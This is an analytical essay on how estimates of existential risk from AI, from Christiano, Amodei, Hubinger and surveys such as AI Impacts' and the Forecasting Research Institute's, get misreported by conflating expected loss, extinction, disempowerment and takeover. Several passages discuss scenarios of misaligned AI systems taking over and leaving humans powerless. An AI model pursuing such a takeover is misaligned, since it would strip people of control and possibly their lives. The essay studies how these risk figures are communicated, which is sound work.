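In March 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander published *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* on Astral Codex Ten. The post opens by contrasting people who think "the risk of human extinction is zero" with people who think it is any other number. It then lists estimates from people who are concerned, starting at 2% and ending above 90%. One line reads "Paul Christiano says 10 - 20%".

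Readers would naturally take the line to mean that Christiano thinks humanity has a 10–20% chance of going extinct. It omits expected value, alignment and how uncertain the figure is. Alexander did note that the 50% from Holden Karnofsky, who then led the funder Open Philanthropy, was an answer to "a somewhat related question". He evidently saw that not everyone on the list had estimated the same thing, but he added no such note to Christiano's range.

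The opening sentence seems to have been vaguer at first. The text that accompanied a podcast version of the post later that month mentions people who think "the risk is zero", without the words "of human extinction". Alexander apparently added those words afterwards and left the figures unchanged. Most readers would still have taken the original wording to mean extinction, because Alexander followed the list with his own estimate of about 33% and wrote that it was "very plausible that we die".

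Alexander linked the words "says 10 - 20%" to a source. A wiki that indexes his blog records the link in its entry *Paul Christiano* but not the address, so the source of the range is uncertain. It is probably the AXRP interview, where Christiano had given the same range fifteen months earlier as an estimate of the harm from failing to align AI. If so, Alexander turned an expected loss into a probability of extinction in a single step.

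Alexander may instead have relied on a forum comment in which Christiano used this range as a probability. Christiano put the risk of misalignment this century at about 20%, or 10–20% counting only the period before AI systems are "in the driver's seat". Including the other dangers of the transition to AI, he estimated the total existential risk from AI this century at perhaps 40%, with extinction making up about half of it. If Alexander relied on this comment, he mistook a probability of misalignment for a probability of extinction, rather than misreading an expected loss.

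Judging by the comment, Alexander's readers were probably not badly misled about the size of the number. In it, Christiano puts the probability of extinction at about 20%, the top of the range in the list. Mistaking an expected loss for an extinction probability usually overstates the chance that everyone dies, but here it would have given an answer that was roughly right or somewhat too low. The AXRP figure covers only alignment failures, while the 20% covers every danger from AI, and this difference in scope happens to counteract the usual overstatement.

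A later retelling changes the claim more. Longterm Wiki's *Paul Christiano*, a biography on a reference site about AI risk, gives his "current risk assessment" as a 10–20% probability of existential risk from AI this century. A table comparing researchers then lists his p(doom) as about 15%, next to about 90% for Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI.

The page cites no source for these figures, but its description of them is wrong whichever statement they came from. The AXRP range was an expected loss with no time limit, and the forum comment put existential risk from AI this century at about 40%. The 15% appears to be the midpoint of the range. Using the midpoint turns a deliberately rough answer into a single number that looks like a considered estimate. The site rates the page's quality at 39 out of 100, and the page is more useful as an example of how the number has spread than as a guide to Christiano's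 views.

Some pages have replaced the old range with figures from 2023, which can introduce new errors. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* gives 20% as Christiano's probability of extinction, although its footnote quotes a question about whether most humans would die. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, lists him at 50%, and neither this figure nor the 20% was originally an expected loss.

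### How common the mistake could be

Shah, Aird, Heninger, Alexander and the Longterm Wiki biography all restated one of Christiano's two numbers or a similar one. Shah and Aird kept the expected loss. Only Heninger's table both cites one of the interviews and labels the figure a probability in a column heading, but the same row describes the figure correctly. Alexander's list and the biography have more misleading wording, but the source of their figures is unconfirmed. Between zero and three of the five retellings therefore turned an expected loss into a probability, depending on where the figures in Alexander's list and the biography came from and whether a wrong column heading counts.

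These five cases would be a poor basis for an error rate even if all the sources were known. They are not independent, since Heninger worked from Aird's database. They also come from blogs, forums and reference sites whose writers follow the AI debate closely. Journalists work from different material and may mistake an expected loss for a probability more often or less often than these writers do.

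It is also hard to know how many other doom percentages are expected losses. Christiano's could be identified as one because Fernandez asked about an odd word. Someone who says "maybe 10%" on a podcast and gets no follow-up question may have meant an expected loss or the chance that everyone dies. To measure how often people confuse the two, a researcher would have to choose a sample of speakers without knowing how others had quoted them, ask each what the figure meant, and then check every retelling.

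## News reports of doom percentages, checked against what the speakers said

No known news report has presented an actual expected-loss figure as a chance of extinction. In the documented cases where journalists misreported a doom percentage, the speaker had given the probability of one event and the journalist reported it as the probability of another. Usually the speaker meant a broad disaster that many people might survive, and the journalist described it as human extinction.

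The lack of examples of journalists misreading expected losses doesn't show that they understand them, because they may never have come across one. Christiano gave his two expected-loss figures in long technical interviews. The news reports below draw on a general podcast, a conference appearance, public lectures and posts on X, where the speakers gave probabilities.

### Two numbers on the Bankless podcast

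In April 2023 Christiano, who ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless that there was "maybe" a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead. He also said that, overall, there was maybe a 50-50 chance of "doom" shortly after AI systems reach human level. Bove (2023) quoted both figures in the Fortune article *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*.

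The second number, 50%, seems to have been so much higher partly because it included disasters that no AI system would have chosen, such as a war fought with new weapons. According to The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'*, Christiano expected change to accelerate within about a year of AI becoming "a pretty big deal", and said that a lot of things "may feel like AI problems" because they would happen so soon after people build AI.

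On April 27 Christiano published a breakdown of his views, largely because he had seen people misinterpret the numbers from a podcast. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI that could make human labor obsolete.

| Event | Probability | What makes it up |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI systems that humans build; 7% later, by smarter AI that those systems build |
| Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
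| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% mass death without a takeover; 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

The three events overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some futures more than once. For example, a takeover that kills most people belongs to all three. The 46% includes all of the 20%, and the other 26 percentage points cover futures in which humanity has ruined its future but at least half of all people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives.

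The "50-50 chance of doom" was probably this 46% rounded, and the 11% for a takeover that kills most people is consistent with the podcast's 10–20%. All of these figures are probabilities of events, not expected losses, so someone who reads the 46% as the chance that everyone dies has confused existential catastrophe with extinction.

Christiano gave no separate figure for extinction. Since most people die in any extinction, his estimate for extinction within the ten years can be at most 20%. He called the 9% the chance that "most humans die" in one place and "additional extinction probability" in another. In the comments he said he had been imprecise because he had assumed the two probabilities were very similar.

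### "Most humans" and the expected share killed

Christiano also clarified in the comments that by "most" he meant more than half of all humans. He added that the probability he gave was fairly close to his estimate of the expected fraction of humans killed.

That expected fraction accounts for partial losses, but it measures lives rather than the value of the future, so it isn't the kind of expected loss he gave in 2019 and 2021. A permanent dystopia in which nobody dies early would not increase it.

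The two numbers didn't have to be close. If there is a 20% chance that more than half of humanity dies, the expected fraction killed could be anywhere from just over 10% to 60%. It is lowest if those disasters kill just over half of humanity and nobody dies otherwise, and highest if they kill everyone and half of humanity dies in every other future. Both numbers would be 20% if, for example, the disasters killed 80% of people on average, contributing 16 percentage points, and an average of 5% died in the other futures, contributing 4.

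So swapping one of Christiano's figures for the other would have done little harm in this case. Neither figure is the chance of extinction, which could be zero in the example just described.

### Another 50%

The same discussion contains another 50% figure that a careless reader could confuse with the 50% for doom. Christiano's published figures assumed that people would try to prevent a disaster. When a commenter asked about a world without such efforts, Christiano put the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build at about 50%, compared with 15% in his main estimate. He thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely if nobody ever made an effort, though he doubted that "no effort" had a clear meaning.

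Some close followers of the AI debate had also misjudged Christiano's broad figure of 46%, but unlike the newspapers, they guessed too low. One commenter, who put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%. Another pointed out that the 46% leaves out some bad outcomes. It excludes an immortal dictator who rules for a thousand years before a good future begins, because the damage isn't irreversible, although few people would call that a good outcome.

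Christiano asked readers to treat all the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures". He wrote that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. Only the 15% was closely related to his day job, and he advised people not to defer to any of the figures.

### How the press described the 50%

Bove's article and the Independent's both appeared on May 3, six days after Christiano published his breakdown, but neither mentions it. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?*, which relied on a Business Insider report, doesn't mention it either. Bankless had promoted the episode before its release with *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, in which one of its writers, Hoffman, summarized the answer for subscribers.

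| | Figure in the headline | Words for the 50% | Words for the 10–20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman | None | Not mentioned | Misalignment with "a catastrophic outcome for the human race" |
| Bove | 10–20% | "Chance of doom", in a quotation | Takeover with "many, most humans dead" |
| The Independent | 50% | "Doom", in a quotation, soon after "the destruction of humanity" | Not mentioned |
| TechRadar | 50% | "The doom of humankind" | Takeover with many or most humans dead |

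Bove's headline is the most careful of the four. It pairs the 10–20% with the outcome Christiano attached to it, a takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. But the article opens with AI that might "even annihilate" humanity, then quotes the 50-50 figure without explaining what "doom" includes. A reader could conclude that Christiano had given two different odds for much the same thing.

The Independent is more misleading because it left out the 10–20%. Its second paragraph reports that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity", and the next gives his 50/50. Most readers would conclude that he thought extinction was as likely as not. But he had put the chance of most people dying within ten years of powerful AI at 20%, and extinction can't be more likely than that, so readers who took the 50% as his chance of extinction in that period would have overestimated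 it by a factor of at least two and a half. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term *potential*, fits the 50% quite well.

TechRadar made the same mistake in its opening and then partly corrected it. The article begins with a 50% chance of "the doom of humankind", but later gives the 10–20% figure for a takeover with mass death and says Christiano thinks this outcome is much less likely. Attentive readers would notice that "doom" must include something besides mass death, but TechRadar never explains what.

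Christiano's wording made this confusion easy. He did not define "doom" in the passages the newspapers quoted, and both Bove and the Independent also quoted him on "the most likely way we die". A reporter who heard "doom" and "we die" in one interview had some reason to think they referred to the same event. The breakdown would have settled the question, but it appeared after the podcast, on sites that a general reporter may not check.

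### Amodei's 25%

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a figure that is harder to interpret because he explained it even less. In September 2025 Jim VandeHei, the chief executive of Axios, asked him on stage for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well".

Amodei's figure is an event probability, but his answer doesn't make clear which outcomes count. They might include extinction, a lasting dictatorship or a war fought with AI-designed weapons. The two numbers add up to 100%, so taken literally they leave no chance of a mediocre future. Amodei was probably speaking loosely, although someone who sorts futures into very good and very bad ones, as Bostrom suggests, could mean it literally. Nothing in the quoted answer suggests that he was calculating an expected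 loss.

Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) quoted Amodei's words unchanged in its headline, but defined p(doom) as the probability that things go badly with AI, "specifically that it destroys humanity". Readers who combine that definition with his number get a 25% chance of extinction, which Amodei never stated. A social media post about the exchange described VandeHei's question more loosely, as asking for the probability that AI "ends in disaster".

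Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) also reported Amodei's estimate as a 10–25% chance that AI "could destroy humanity". In September 2026, Axios gave the same range for "a catastrophic outcome", which is a broader event. Readers who saw only the 2024 article would have had no reason to suspect that the range might include outcomes that people survive.

Two other outlets reported the 2025 answer. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* describes the 25% as the chance of a "society-ending disaster", which is broader than extinction but still more specific than what Amodei said. The headline of Windows Central's *Anthropic CEO warns of a 25% chance* goes on to say that AI "could threaten job losses and security risks", but near the end the article calls the same 25% the chance of "AI dooming us all". The headline greatly understates what the figure meant.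 Amodei said separately in that conversation that he expected unemployment to rise as AI took over white-collar work, so the 25% can hardly refer to job losses.

TechRadar also made the reverse of the expected-loss mistake by presenting a probability as a share of value lost. Its writer ends by asking what people should do if the future is "75% brilliant and 25% broken". Amodei had given a 25% chance of a bad future, but this phrase describes a single future that is a quarter bad. Taken literally, it would mean an expected loss of 25% with no chance of losing half or more of the future's value, like Dev's certainty of losing one-fifth. The phrase is probably a flourish, and TechRadar had given the chance correctly earlier in the article.

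### Hubinger's "more than 10%"

Reporters can accurately put extinction in a headline when the speaker names it. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Hubinger, still at the company, publicly agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Fortune (2026) quoted both of Hubinger's sentences in full.

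The headline of McGreevy (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, kept the event, the number and the deadline from the researcher's statement. CBS News' headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, kept the event and the number. Both are as alarming as the headlines about Christiano's 50%, but here the researcher's own statement was just as alarming.

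KEYT, a California television station, reported on its website that Hubinger believed the chance was "under 10%", but Hubinger had given 10% as a minimum. Egypt Independent carried the same sentence in otherwise matching text, so the two sites probably shared one faulty story.

Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, attributed the warning about the next ten years to Coxon. But Coxon's post, as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". The year 2036 fits Hubinger's estimate instead. Because the disaster was clearly defined, there was no confusion about survivors, but there were still errors in numbers, names and dates.

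Hubinger's figure also changed how journalists presented older, vaguer ones. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that influential people in AI had echoed Hubinger's position for years, and cites Amodei's 25% as an example. Axios quoted Amodei correctly but used his words to support a statement about everyone dying, which gave the percentage a new meaning.

### From "takeover" to "kill most of us"

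Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation the day after Hubinger's post and issued his own warning. He expected that people who built superintelligence without more robust alignment would permanently lose control of it, and he wrote that "if that happens then most people could die." He described these deaths only as a possible result of losing control.

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) presented Geoffrey Hinton and Christiano as agreeing with Hubinger. The headline fits Hinton, who had told the BBC that a 10% risk of extinction seemed "a not unreasonable estimate". It goes further than Christiano did. Semafor quoted him on an irreversible loss of control and the possible deaths of most people, but he had given no probability and hadn't said that everyone would die.

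Christiano was more explicit that November in Toronto, at the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI risk that Hinton hosts. Christiano opened by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and where a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as someone trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards. Even if people survived, he said, it would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty".

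*Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes the opening at length. It reports that Christiano called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. Yet according to its subtitle, a top AI researcher said on Tuesday that AI "will probably kill most of us".

The quoted opening doesn't support that subtitle. The coin flip refers to a 50% chance of takeover, under one assumption about the pace of development, and mass death is only one possible result of a takeover. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of a takeover at 22% and of a takeover that kills most people within ten years at 11%. If that ratio still held, a 50% chance of takeover would imply about a 25% chance of a takeover that kills most people. His views may have changed, and the opening quotations are from Monday's lecture, so he may have made a stronger claim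 on Tuesday.

Wells also quotes Christiano telling the audience that, for most people in the room, "the most likely reason they will die" is an AI accident. This is closer to the subtitle but still weaker, because the most likely cause of death can have a probability well below half. If someone has a 30% chance of dying because of AI, a 25% chance of dying of heart disease and smaller chances of dying of other causes, AI is the most likely cause, but it probably won't kill that person.

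Other reporters wrote only of a takeover. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quoted the warning about the next three years in Forbes Australia under a headline about AI "outsmarting human control", and did not present it as a forecast of extinction. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), The Next Web's report on a podcast Christiano recorded with Dwarkesh Patel, includes both the event and the period in its headline. Christiano had told Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

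A 10% risk in the next year alone is a much more urgent warning than Christiano's 22% from 2023, which had no one-year limit. He expected almost all of that 22% risk to fall within ten years of building powerful AI. Someone who compared only the percentages might think that his concern had halved.

### What reporters have to work with

Journalists often quote the broad figure correctly. Axios printed Amodei's "really, really badly", and Bove, Field and Constantin all kept the word "takeover". The distortion comes more often from an added explanation, a subtitle or a nearby figure than from a misquotation.

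Comparisons can also lead readers to take a doom figure as a chance of extinction. Axios asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety warning of a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft "ends in catastrophe". TechRadar compared Amodei's 25% to the chance that a car explodes when the driver turns the key. Both comparisons convey how strange it is to accept such a risk, but they also bring sudden death to mind, even though some of the doom figures Axios discussed include futures in which people survive but lose control.

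Speakers are also responsible for much of the vagueness. Christiano and Amodei each answered a question about "doom" without saying what it included, and a reporter with one sentence from a podcast or stage appearance cannot work out what they meant. Hinton, whose figure of 10–20% appears in many of these articles, told CNN that people who give such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling" (quoted in Axios), so even an accurate headline can make a guess look like a measurement.

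Researchers may also have little reason to separate extinction from other disasters. When a commenter asked about survival after an AI takeover, Christiano replied that he hadn't thought deeply about it, because a world run by AI systems that care little about humans seems bad for people in any case. He wrote that it mattered whether the chance that everyone literally dies was 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it made little difference to what he chose to work on. Newspaper readers who wonder whether they and their families will survive do need an estimate of that chance.

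## Surveys that ask about value lost, and comparisons between researchers

Anyone can look up the question behind a survey figure, which should make the figure easier to interpret than a remark on a podcast. But many questions combine extinction with other disasters, and some mention the value of the future without asking how much of it will be lost. No major survey of AI researchers seems to have asked for an expected loss, although a reader of one survey suggested it in 2021.

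### Five outcomes from good to bad

The most widely quoted figures come from surveys by AI Impacts, the group that interviewed Christiano in 2019. Their main question closely resembles one in a 2012–2013 poll reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016). Müller and Bostrom asked four groups to suppose that machines would someday do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The 170 people who replied divided 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 18% to the worst, labelled "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence and 8% among highly cited AI authors.

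AI Impacts and its collaborators put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% among five outcomes. The worst outcome is labelled "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", so extinction is an example, and the words "existential catastrophe" no longer appear. The 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), received 352 responses, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738.

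| Outcome | Median, 2016 | Mean, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 27% | 10% | 24% |
| On balance good | 25% | 30% | 20% | 26% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 15% | 18% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 14% | 10% | 17% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% | 9% | 5% | 14% |

The 2023 survey was much larger, with 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 9% for the extremely bad outcome.

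Respondents disagreed widely, even though the median stayed at 5%. In 2022 a quarter of them gave the worst outcome no chance, while almost half gave it at least a 10% chance. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* misreported the 2016 median by writing that 5% of 1,634 surveyed experts predicted an extremely catastrophic outcome. In fact, 1,634 was the number of people contacted, and 5% was the median probability that respondents gave, not the share of experts who predicted the outcome. Someone who gives a disaster a 5% chance expects it not to happen. This mistake did not involve expected losses.

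The 5% isn't an extinction probability either. Respondents could also have had a permanent tyranny in mind, and they were assuming that the machines would arrive. Someone who answers 5% but puts the chance of such machines at 80% thinks there is a 4% chance that they will arrive and have an extremely bad effect.

Nor is it an expected loss, because it leaves out the smaller losses in the futures that respondents called "on balance bad".

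### Turning the five answers into an expected loss

Calculating an expected loss requires all five probabilities, a baseline, and the share of value lost in each outcome. AI Impacts asked only for the probabilities.

The calculation also has to use means. The five medians add up to only 80% in 2016 and 60% in 2022, because the middle respondent for one outcome need not be the middle respondent for another. The means add up to 100%, apart from rounding. If all respondents agreed on the loss from each outcome, the expected loss calculated from the means would equal the average of their individual expected losses.

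The next table applies three invented sets of losses to the 2022 means. The first two measure losses against an extremely good future. In the first, losses rise in even steps as outcomes get worse, while the second reflects the view that only an extremely good future is worth much. The third measures losses against a neutral future, so good outcomes count as negative losses.

| Outcome | Mean, 2022 | Even steps | Only the best is worth much | Against a neutral future |
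|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 24% | 0% | 0% | −100% |
| On balance good | 26% | 25% | 90% | −25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 75% | 100% | 25% |
| Extremely bad | 14% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Expected loss** | | **42%** | **72%** | **−12%** |

The same answers can therefore mean that AI researchers expect to lose 72% of the future's value or to gain 12%. The neutral baseline, which gives the 12% gain, probably fits the question best because AI Impacts asked how positive or negative the impact would be. But a longtermist could reasonably use the 72% figure.

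### Extinction or disempowerment

In 2022 AI Impacts added direct questions to find out what respondents meant by "extremely bad". Each asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but the cause or the deadline varied. No respondent saw more than one version.

| Cause and deadline | 2022: mean, median (respondents) | 2023: mean, median (respondents) |
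|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 15.7%, 5% (149) | 16.2%, 5% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 20.5%, 10% (162) | 19.4%, 10% (661) |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | 14.4%, 5% (655) |

These answers are probabilities of an event, not expected losses, and the event is close to existential catastrophe. A respondent who was sure that humanity would survive forever under total AI control could answer 100%. Yet Grace and colleagues present the results under a heading about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and their table's caption mentions only extinction. Elsewhere on its wiki, AI Impacts summarizes the answers as a "5-10% chance on extinction risk". Both descriptions leave out disempowerment, so they present the probability of a broader catastrophe as the probability of extinction.

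The medians for the direct questions were close to the 5% for "extremely bad", so Grace and colleagues suggested that most people who worried about extremely bad outcomes had extinction or disempowerment in mind. The means fit this explanation less well. In 2023, the mean was 9% for the extremely bad outcome but 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, which seems to be the narrower event. Some respondents may not consider disempowerment extremely bad. People may also give a disaster a lower probability when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they consider it alone.

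The answers about losing control are also too high to be consistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to cause a disaster, so a disaster of that kind can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that the gap could be chance, since different people had answered the two versions, or that a more specific story may have seemed more plausible. The gap returned in 2023, when the samples were large enough that chance alone would produce a difference of 3.2 points less than one time in a hundred, so the wording probably raised the answers.

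### A future "drastically less" valuable

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk, at organizations including MIRI, OpenAI and Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. Both questions asked how likely it was that the future's overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". One question asked about this happening because of too little technical research on AI safety, and the mean answer was about 30% and the median 20%. The other asked about it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them "wanted/intended", and the mean was about 40% and the median 30%.

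The answers are probabilities of a yes-or-no event, but they are easy to mistake for expected losses because the questions mention value. Bensinger didn't say how large a loss would count. Christiano had commented on the draft wording, but Bensinger still asked for a probability in the final version.

Any estimate of the expected loss depends heavily on the missing threshold. Suppose no outcome beats the baseline and none is worse than a total loss. If "drastically less" means a loss of at least 10%, a mean probability of 40% is compatible with an average expected loss of 4% to 46%. If it means at least 90%, the range is 36% to 94%.

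Bensinger favored a low threshold. He thought failing to settle one galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe, but losing 10% of all reachable galaxies would be. Commenters pointed out that Ord reserves the term for cases where very little of humanity's potential remains. Bensinger had left the phrase vague partly because he thought the exact threshold hardly mattered if a failure with advanced AI almost always destroyed 98% or more of the future's value.

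One reader could not tell whether "drastically less" was relative or absolute. A future that is 99.9% as good as it could have been is hardly worse in relative terms. But if the future could be astronomically valuable, the missing 0.1% is a huge absolute loss, and almost any imperfection would count as drastic. The reader suggested stating a percentage, or asking instead for the expected fraction of the future's value that would be lost. Bensinger replied that he had meant a large relative change and agreed that a percentage would have been better. He later said a number would make expected-value calculations easier.

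He also said that no respondent had mentioned this confusion, but some of their written comments describe other confusions. One person who answered 20% wasn't sure whether to count a future far better than the present that could have been drastically better still, and "split the difference". Another answered 50% to the question about AI systems but thought the figure would be about 15% on a narrower reading. The 50% included futures in which nobody ever builds AI capable enough to bring about a nearly ideal world. Both figures reflect the same expectations about what will happen.

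### Why a similar survey got lower numbers

Clarke and colleagues had surveyed a similar group in August 2020. They wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The respondents' mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%.

They used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe and counted any that better development, deployment or governance of AI could have prevented. That included wars, deliberate misuse, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall far short of what was possible. This is broader than Bensinger's question about AI systems that don't do what people intended, so the answers should have been higher, but the mean was 17 points lower and the median 20 points lower.

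Someone who helped run the 2020 survey thought that a "drastically less" valuable future sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", though the two phrases were meant to be nearly equivalent. Some respondents may also have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, because people often skip definitions. In that case the 23% averages answers to two different questions, and nobody can tell how many people answered each.

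The samples differed too. MIRI employees made up 5 of the 27 people who gave Bensinger their affiliation, compared with 1 of 43 in the earlier survey, and their mean answer about AI systems was 80%. Based on the subgroup means Bensinger published, the overall mean would have been about 35% without those five people, so they account for less than a third of the gap. Among people who named another employer, the mean was 28% and the median 26%. That mean is close to the 23% in the earlier survey, but the median is still far above 10%. Some of the 17 people who gave no affiliation may also have been MIRI employees.

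The answer formats may also have mattered. Bensinger let people write any number, while Clarke and colleagues offered a list with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger suspected that such a list makes low answers seem normal. Grace and colleagues cite an extreme example from another study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by almost six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

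A recent forum discussion or Bensinger's own well-known pessimism may also have influenced his respondents. Nobody can separate these effects afterwards, because the two surveys differed in so many ways. A researcher could measure the effect of wording by randomly giving each respondent in one sample one of the two phrases, as AI Impacts did with its direct questions.

### Fifteen estimates in one ranking

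Michael Aird compared Bensinger's survey results with about fifteen earlier estimates, including Christiano's expected-loss figure. He warned that most of the estimates were not directly comparable, but he still ranked the survey's results as roughly the fourth highest and asked why they weren't nearer the middle.

Ten estimates were notably lower than the survey's results, and Aird himself noted a restriction on five of them:

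- Joseph Carlsmith's covered one type of scenario before 2070.
- Ord's focused on the next hundred years.
- Attendees at a 2008 conference had estimated only the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI.
- Shah's covered only AI systems that act against humans.
- Christiano's covered only one type of alignment failure.

The first four figures are probabilities, and a shorter period or a narrower event can only lower a probability. The people who gave them may have been just as worried as Bensinger's respondents and still have given lower numbers.

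Christiano's figure isn't a probability, but including it had little effect on the comparison. Without it, the survey's results would still rank about fourth, among fourteen estimates instead of fifteen.

Aird considered whether different definitions explained the high ranking, but doubted they could account for so large a gap. For instance, he guessed that the conference attendees would have attributed more than half of the existential risk from AI to extinction by superintelligence. If so, their figure for the whole risk would have been less than double the one they gave. Another commenter found it plausible that people state lower numbers in public to avoid seeming strange. Aird replied that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower results. He leaned towards explaining the gap by something unusual about Bensinger's survey, but remained puzzled.

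His reasoning was careful, but ranking such different figures cannot show who is more worried. He would have needed each person's answer to the same question.

### Extinction and collapse by the numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, uses numerical thresholds instead of words like "drastically". For a tournament whose results it published in 2023, it defined extinction as a human population below 5,000 and a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe. The medians for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, were 0.38% and 2.13%.

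With two figures for each group, readers can see how much the event matters. Even this definition of extinction is slightly too broad, since it would count a world with 4,000 survivors as extinct.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics for eight weeks of discussion. According to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% at the end, and the skeptics' was 0.12%.

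Josh Rosenberg, who co-wrote the study, explained in forum comments as Jhrosenberg that it defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Such a collapse meant annual world output below $1 trillion or a population below one million, beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years.

Under that definition, permanent disempowerment is not a catastrophe if enough people survive and the economy keeps running. Jhrosenberg wrote that the team first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but could not find satisfactory criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the destruction of humanity's potential.

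In the same exchange, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed a definition of AI takeover that covers some of these futures. A future would count as a takeover if the AI systems in control were never meant to succeed humanity, or were meant to but turned out to be seriously misaligned. Greenblatt regretted that the definition had to be so complex. It would also be harder to apply than a population count, because it requires deciding what people had intended.

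How far apart the two groups seemed depended on the event they were asked about. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's figure was more than 160 times the skeptics'. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a wider set of outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, major population declines and very low self-reported well-being. The worried group's median for these was 40% and the skeptics' was 30%.

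The wider definition can't fully explain the difference, because the time period changed too. The worried group placed most of its risk before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The figures for 2100 therefore partly reflect a disagreement about timing.

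### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Some new surveys still combine extinction and disempowerment, as AI Impacts did. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event using an adapted version of the question about AI advances. The mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI Impacts' respondents in 2023. The paper attributes the gap largely to differences in who answered, when and how. The audience had chosen to attend, the new question contained an extra phrase about "unimpeded" AI development, and people picked ranges instead of writing numbers.

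In February 2026 the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees for the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the mean was 34% and the median 25%. Their comments suggest they did not all have the same event in mind. One put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment considerably more likely, but not necessarily bad. Another did not count futures in which humans' considered preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone.

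The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses a more precise threshold. Between May and June 2026, members of its expert panel estimated the chance that AI would cause more than 10% of the world's people to die within a five-year period. The median expert gives this a 5% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, or 1% and 2% if it is slow. A catastrophe could meet this threshold even if nearly nine-tenths of humanity survived and later recovered, but a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody would not meet it.

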